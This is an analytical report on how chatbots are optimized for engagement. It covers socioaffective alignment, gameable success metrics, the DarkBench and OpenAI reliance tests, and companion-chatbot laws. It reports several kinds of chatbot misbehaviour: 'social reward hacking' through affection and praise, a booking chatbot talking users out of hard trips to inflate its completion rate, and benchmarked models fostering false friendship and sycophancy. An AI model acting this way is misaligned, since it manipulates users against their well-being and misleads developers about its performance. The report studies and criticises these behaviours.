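Asking users what they want can also give a different answer from measuring their engagement. Twitter users, for example, said they wanted fewer of the political tweets that engagement ranking had picked for them. A correction can also leave the choice to users. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, people who received a tool for limiting their own phone use chose to use it. The charge of paternalism is strongest against a developer who restricts users who know how the product affects them and later say they are still glad they use it a lot.

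### Socioaffective alignment

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that the usual account of alignment leaves out the relationship between a person and a chatbot. In that account, the system learns people's goals from their feedback. But someone who talks to the same chatbot every day may come to want different things and judge its replies differently, so the system influences both the goals it is supposed to learn and the feedback it learns them from. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning a system with human goals while taking this mutual influence into account.

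Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for a chatbot's use of social cues, such as affection or praise, to get longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Neither the chatbot nor its developer has to intend it. They also connect attachment to an older concern in AI safety, that a system might resist being changed or shut down. Even if a companion app doesn't resist, its users may grieve and protest on its behalf, as users of Replika and GPT-4o did.

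The proposal sets out three dilemmas, each tied to a basic psychological need:

- Competence: should a chatbot give people what they want now, or challenge them in ways that help them later?
- Autonomy: how can people make choices that are really their own when the chatbot helps to shape what they prefer?
- Relatedness: how should the comfort of an AI companion weigh against the need for human company?

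One objection is that the paper raises questions without giving a way to settle them. In the three-style example, a developer who accepted the whole paper would know to look at later endorsement and ask how the chatbot had affected it, but not how much weight to give it. The paper's choice of needs could also be criticized as paternalistic, since some people may value comfort more than growth.

The proposal does at least specify what researchers should measure. Kirk and colleagues call for studies of real interactions over time, because most earlier research relied on single sessions. Kirk's four-week British trial was one such study.

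## Measures and rules meant to limit engagement optimization

### Other ways to measure success

A developer who stops optimizing for return visits still has to judge which version of a chatbot is better. The table lists five other measures and an easy way to inflate each.

| Measure | How a developer computes it | An easy way to inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Tasks finished ÷ tasks started | Steer users away from hard tasks |
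| Later rating | Average rating given days or weeks after a conversation | Ask only people who still use the product |
| Long-run retention | Users active after six months ÷ users who joined | Build a habit, or count a tapped notification as use |
| Well-being survey | Change in score with the new version − change with the old one | Ask right after a pleasant chat |
| Holdout experiment | Average outcome with all recent changes − average outcome without them | Report only the outcomes that improved |

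Task completion is the measure closest to OpenAI's aim in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), that people leave "having done what [they] came for". The measure works well when someone wants to repair a spreadsheet but poorly when they want companionship.

The completion rate can also rise while the chatbot finishes fewer tasks. Suppose users bring 600 tasks to a chatbot and it finishes 480, or 80 percent. It then learns to talk users out of 100 hard tasks, 30 of which it would have finished. It now finishes 450 out of 500, or 90 percent. The booking chatbot trained on simulated users similarly learned to talk travelers out of their trips. A developer can guard against this by tracking the number of finished tasks as well as the rate, and by checking the results without relying on the chatbot's own reports.

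Ratings given later can reflect consequences that people can't see at first. *RLHS* (2025) tests a way to avoid the wait by showing people how a chatbot's advice would turn out. The researchers trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on immediate ratings and another on ratings given with partial hindsight. Participants rated a copy straight after using it, then again once they knew more about the outcome. The copy trained on immediate ratings started marginally ahead, averaging 3.74, but its ratings fell sharply in hindsight. The other copy averaged 3.71 in hindsight, with no detectable decline, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have picked the worse copy.

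A simulated outcome can't cover everything that happens after someone confronts a colleague or leaves a partner. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) therefore argues for collecting people's judgments repeatedly over time. These judgments can mislead if the people a chatbot helped are more likely to respond. Suppose a chatbot helped 700 of 1,000 users, and a month later 20 percent of those it helped answered a survey, compared with 5 percent of the rest. The developer would hear from 140 users it helped and 15 it didn't, and conclude that it helped about 90 percent. Paying a random sample to respond, including people who have stopped using the chatbot, would reduce this error.

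Long-run retention reflects the gradual disappointment that Facebook and YouTube found among users shown low-quality posts and videos, but dependence raises it too. It also takes months to measure. Meta released a new version of its social chatbot about once a month, so a six-month retention figure would describe a version that the company had since replaced several times.

Well-being surveys measure what matters most, but it is hard to tell from them what caused a change. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice. The researchers asked for each person's main purpose in using the app, and had a language model classify the keywords people used to describe their relationship with its characters. Because many participants had several purposes, asking only for the main one would have missed some companionship. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being in the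 study, through less contact with other people. Something else in these users' lives could have caused both. A company could find out more by randomly assigning users to versions of its app and surveying them before and after.

In a holdout experiment, a company withholds a series of changes from a random group of users for months. This can reveal a drift too gradual for ordinary A/B tests to detect. Suppose 2 percent of users say a chatbot is their main source of companionship, and each monthly release raises that share by 0.1 percentage points. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting the effect of one release would take about 310,000 users per group. After twelve releases, the gap between the groups would be 1.2 points, and fewer than 3,000 users per group would be enough to detect it.

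The company still has to ask the question, because a holdout that records only usage measures only engagement, though over a longer period. It also has to give the holdout group any safety fixes. Because both groups use the chatbot, comparing them can't show whether people would be better off without one.

### Benchmarks for engagement-seeking replies

Outsiders can test a company's models, even though they can't run experiments on its users. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests models for dark patterns, which are design tricks that influence people against their own intentions. The researchers wrote 660 prompts, with help from language models, to provoke six such patterns. They collected one reply to each prompt from each of 14 models and had three models judge every reply.

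One category is "user retention", which here means trying to create a sense of friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. It does not refer to the share of users who come back. The table shows the share of replies that the judges flagged for user retention and for sycophancy.

| Model | "User retention" | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 3% |
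| GPT-4 | 65% | 9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 16% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 24% |
| Average of all 14 | 77% | 13% |

Claude 3 Opus had the lowest sycophancy score of the 14 models, yet the judges flagged 84 percent of its replies for "user retention". A developer who tested only for sycophancy would have missed this. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current chatbots.

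The scores also don't show how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use, because the prompts were meant to provoke it. The benchmark uses only one reply per prompt, so it can't detect what develops over weeks, and it has no category for replies to a goodbye. In the farewell experiment, the reply that kept people in the conversation longest hinted at one more thing to say and didn't claim friendship. Kran and colleagues also couldn't systematically test the private system prompts that companies add to their chatbots.

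The judges are a further weakness. All three were among the models under test, and the one from Google rated Google's models as less biased toward their own brand than the other two judges did. Human experts reviewed the samples, which helps. But even a good judge distorts low rates:

flagged share = (share of bad replies caught × true rate) + (share of good replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

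If a model judge catches 90 percent of bad replies and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones, it flags 6.7 percent of all replies when 2 percent are bad. If a new version of the chatbot halves the share of bad replies to 1 percent, the flagged share falls only to 5.9 percent. Model judges are therefore better at identifying a chatbot that misbehaves most of the time than at measuring progress once bad replies are rare.

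Kran and colleagues suggest that developers train models on DarkBench to remove dark patterns. This might improve the models, but their later DarkBench scores would be weak evidence of how they behave on other prompts.

Later benchmarks examine companionship more closely. *INTIMA* (2025) has 368 prompts based on what Reddit users wrote about their chatbots. It tests for replies that encourage companionship and replies that discourage it, because chatbots often give both. *CompanionBench* (2026) uses interactive conversations in Chinese and English to distinguish substance from warmth. For example, it tests whether a chatbot challenges someone when it should instead of affirming them, and whether it has earned a person's trust before they confide in it. This standard is fairer for a companion app than DarkBench's, which mostly treats friendliness as a fault.

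### OpenAI's release tests

OpenAI added a test for emotional reliance in October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes the test as a check for replies that break the company's policies on "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". A language model grades the replies. In a newer version, simulated users try to draw out bad replies over a long conversation, and the score is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with policy.

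OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives results for the model that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for Plus and Pro subscribers in August.

| Test with simulated users | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The share of messages that broke policy on emotional reliance rose from 1.1 to 3.9 percent. OpenAI calls the two models largely comparable and treats only the drop on self-harm as statistically significant. The 2.8-point rise would be significant with about 240 independent messages per model, but the test probably had the equivalent of fewer, since messages from the same conversation aren't independent. If so, the test was too small to reliably detect even a tripling of violations.

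Scoring each message separately also makes long conversations look safer than they are. If every reply has a 96.1 percent chance of complying, the chance of at least one violation in 20 replies is 1 − 0.961²⁰, or 55 percent. If every reply has a 98.9 percent chance of complying, the chance of a violation falls to 20 percent. Violations probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures. OpenAI also chose hard cases and turned off its other safeguards for the test, so ordinary users would see far fewer violations.

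OpenAI released the model despite its worse results on self-harm. The company reports that online experiments showed no increase in undesirable replies on any of the three topics, and says it will investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. Tracking these replies online is an improvement on April 2025, when OpenAI wasn't yet counting mental health crises in its A/B tests. But the company again gave more weight to reassuring online results than to a warning from another test. It doesn't give the size of the online experiments, and small ones could easily miss an increase in rare harms.

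The August document contains no score for sycophancy, although OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests after the GPT-4o rollback. The company may run such tests without publishing the results.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18. The card also sets a rule for all ages that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships".

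These tests assess the chatbot's replies but don't measure what happens to the user. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) points out that someone can rely on a chatbot too heavily without seeing it as a friend. A person could consult a chatbot forty times a day and receive only acceptable replies, so to find that person, a company would also have to look at how people use the product.

### What companies say they optimize for

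In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also wrote that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. The statement is therefore consistent with the goal Nick Turley's team set two months later of raising daily users by 5 percent. It is also consistent with what OpenAI had done in April, when it chose an update because more people came back to it each day.

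In the statement, OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The example reminder has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither suits someone who wants to stop because the chat was unhelpful, though they can close the app. If OpenAI counted "This was helpful" as a good rating, some of those ratings would come from people who only wanted to leave.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ruled out using them for manipulation or "undermining human autonomy". In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

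The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec takes a position on the conflict between impulse and reflection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that criticizes both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they might regret it, but the decision stays with the user. This is a sensible answer to the charge of paternalism, but it helps less in a case like Alice's, where her earlier and later requests about fast food conflict. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

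Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. The 2025 version contained the same admission. A larger limitation is that the Model Spec mainly describes how a model should behave in a conversation, so a product team can follow it and still choose between two compliant models based on which one gets more return visits.

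Anthropic's January 2026 constitution sets a stricter standard, that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. There is little public evidence of how well Claude meets this standard, and the DarkBench results are for much older models. Users have tended to rate potentially harmful conversations with Claude highly, so Anthropic would have to resist some user feedback to meet the standard.

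Meta's researchers are more open about pursuing engagement. When Han and colleagues explained why they trained on heart emojis, they described retention and engagement as measures of "higher-level satisfaction". They listed next-day return as another signal a developer could use. A developer who equates satisfaction with retention can't tell when users keep returning to something that makes them unhappy.

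Character.AI adopted its restriction on teenagers voluntarily, and a voluntary policy can be fragile. In the company's bankruptcy case, 40 attorneys general warned that its limits on minors were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

### Companion chatbot laws in the United States

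Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, report that those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

California's law, SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. New York's law, in force since November 5, 2025, has a narrower definition. According to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), it covers only chatbots that remember users between sessions, ask them unprompted questions about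 their emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. New York requires companies to remind users every three hours that they are talking to an AI but adds no special duties for minors.

A reminder every three hours would have little effect on most people's use. Even Character.AI's users spent about two hours a day on the app, according to the company.

Ten of the twelve laws add duties for minors, and these bear more directly on engagement. The details vary, but companies must generally take reasonable measures to prevent:

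- manipulative or engagement-maximizing features, such as points or rewards for using the chatbot;
- emotional manipulation and dependency, such as discouraging a child from seeking help from adults.

Regulators can easily see whether an app gives out coins for daily visits, but they have a much harder time telling whether a company chose its current model because teenagers came back to it more often. A broad reading of "engagement-maximizing" might cover that choice, but a regulator would need the company's internal test results to prove why the company made it.

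Connecticut's stricter law forbids a company from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it could reasonably foresee that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Almost any language model can produce a harmful reply with enough prompting, so a strict reading could keep minors off most companion apps.

The definitions matter because people also use general assistants as companions. Five states, including Colorado and Connecticut, cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. Most of the others cover only chatbots that have humanlike features and a continuing relationship with the user. The California and New York laws exempt systems marketed for efficiency or technical assistance, so marketing may affect whether the laws apply, although Rijo writes that only a product's function decides this. In *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, McQue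 (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products.

States have also used other laws against Character.AI. Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued the company in May 2026 over a chatbot that posed as a licensed psychiatrist, and the investigation by several attorneys general found possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law. These cases can punish deception and careless handling of data, but they don't directly address training chatbots to keep users coming back.

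### Federal, European and Chinese measures

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The inquiry sets no rules, but the agency can demand internal documents, which are the best evidence of what a company rewards in training.

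The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques, and Kran and colleagues cite it to argue that manipulating users into staying may be illegal. The ban has applied since February 2025, but it only covers techniques that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that makes an emotional appeal at goodbye and keeps someone for another minute, but it might cover one that pressures a dependent user for months.

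In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would bar companies from making dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal. Chatbots would also have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and let them leave without obstruction. The rule on leaving is the easiest to enforce, since anyone can test it by saying goodbye to a chatbot and reading its reply. The ban on design goals is harder to apply because a company can produce a chatbot that fosters dependence without intending to.

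### Do these laws repeat the mistakes of social media rules?

Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that many bills copy age checks, content restrictions and bans that failed to make social media safer. Ambrose says such rules inconvenience adults and cut children off from useful tools. States have introduced nearly 100 bills, which could also leave companies facing conflicting requirements. Ambrose advises lawmakers not to regulate time limits, blame sycophancy or promote the idea that chatbots are addictive.

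Ambrose agrees that recent suicides and violence show a need for effective regulation and favors parental controls, procedures for conversations about suicide, and more research. Parents could still set time limits for their own children.

The objection to fixed time limits has some support. The trials of chatbot use have not shown that time itself causes harm, and a limit would treat an hour spent on algebra the same as an hour spent with a character playing a possessive boyfriend. The warning about age checks also has some merit, since checking everyone's age means collecting more personal data. But only Colorado and Georgia require companies to estimate users' ages, and Georgia requires this only in proportion to the risk of sexual content.

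The comparison with social media is weaker for rules about what a chatbot writes. Restricting a feed restricts other people's speech, but a companion chatbot's messages urging users to stay come from the company's own product. Lawmakers can ban such messages without limiting how long anyone chats or which topics they discuss.

Sycophancy also deserves more attention than Ambrose gives it. People tend to rate flattering advice highly even when it makes them less willing to repair a relationship. Parents can't easily fix this with a setting, because a flattering conversation may look pleasant to them too.

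Parental controls also depend on parents turning them on. Few parents are likely to, just as few users turned on Meta's option to hide like counts. A law could therefore make the protective setting the default and let parents loosen it.

Such a default requires a way to identify children. Ambrose proposes that parents set a flag once on a child's device for apps to check. Linthicum and colleagues also prefer checking age on the device over checking it separately in each app, but they acknowledge that no trusted third-party system yet exists to do this on a large scale.
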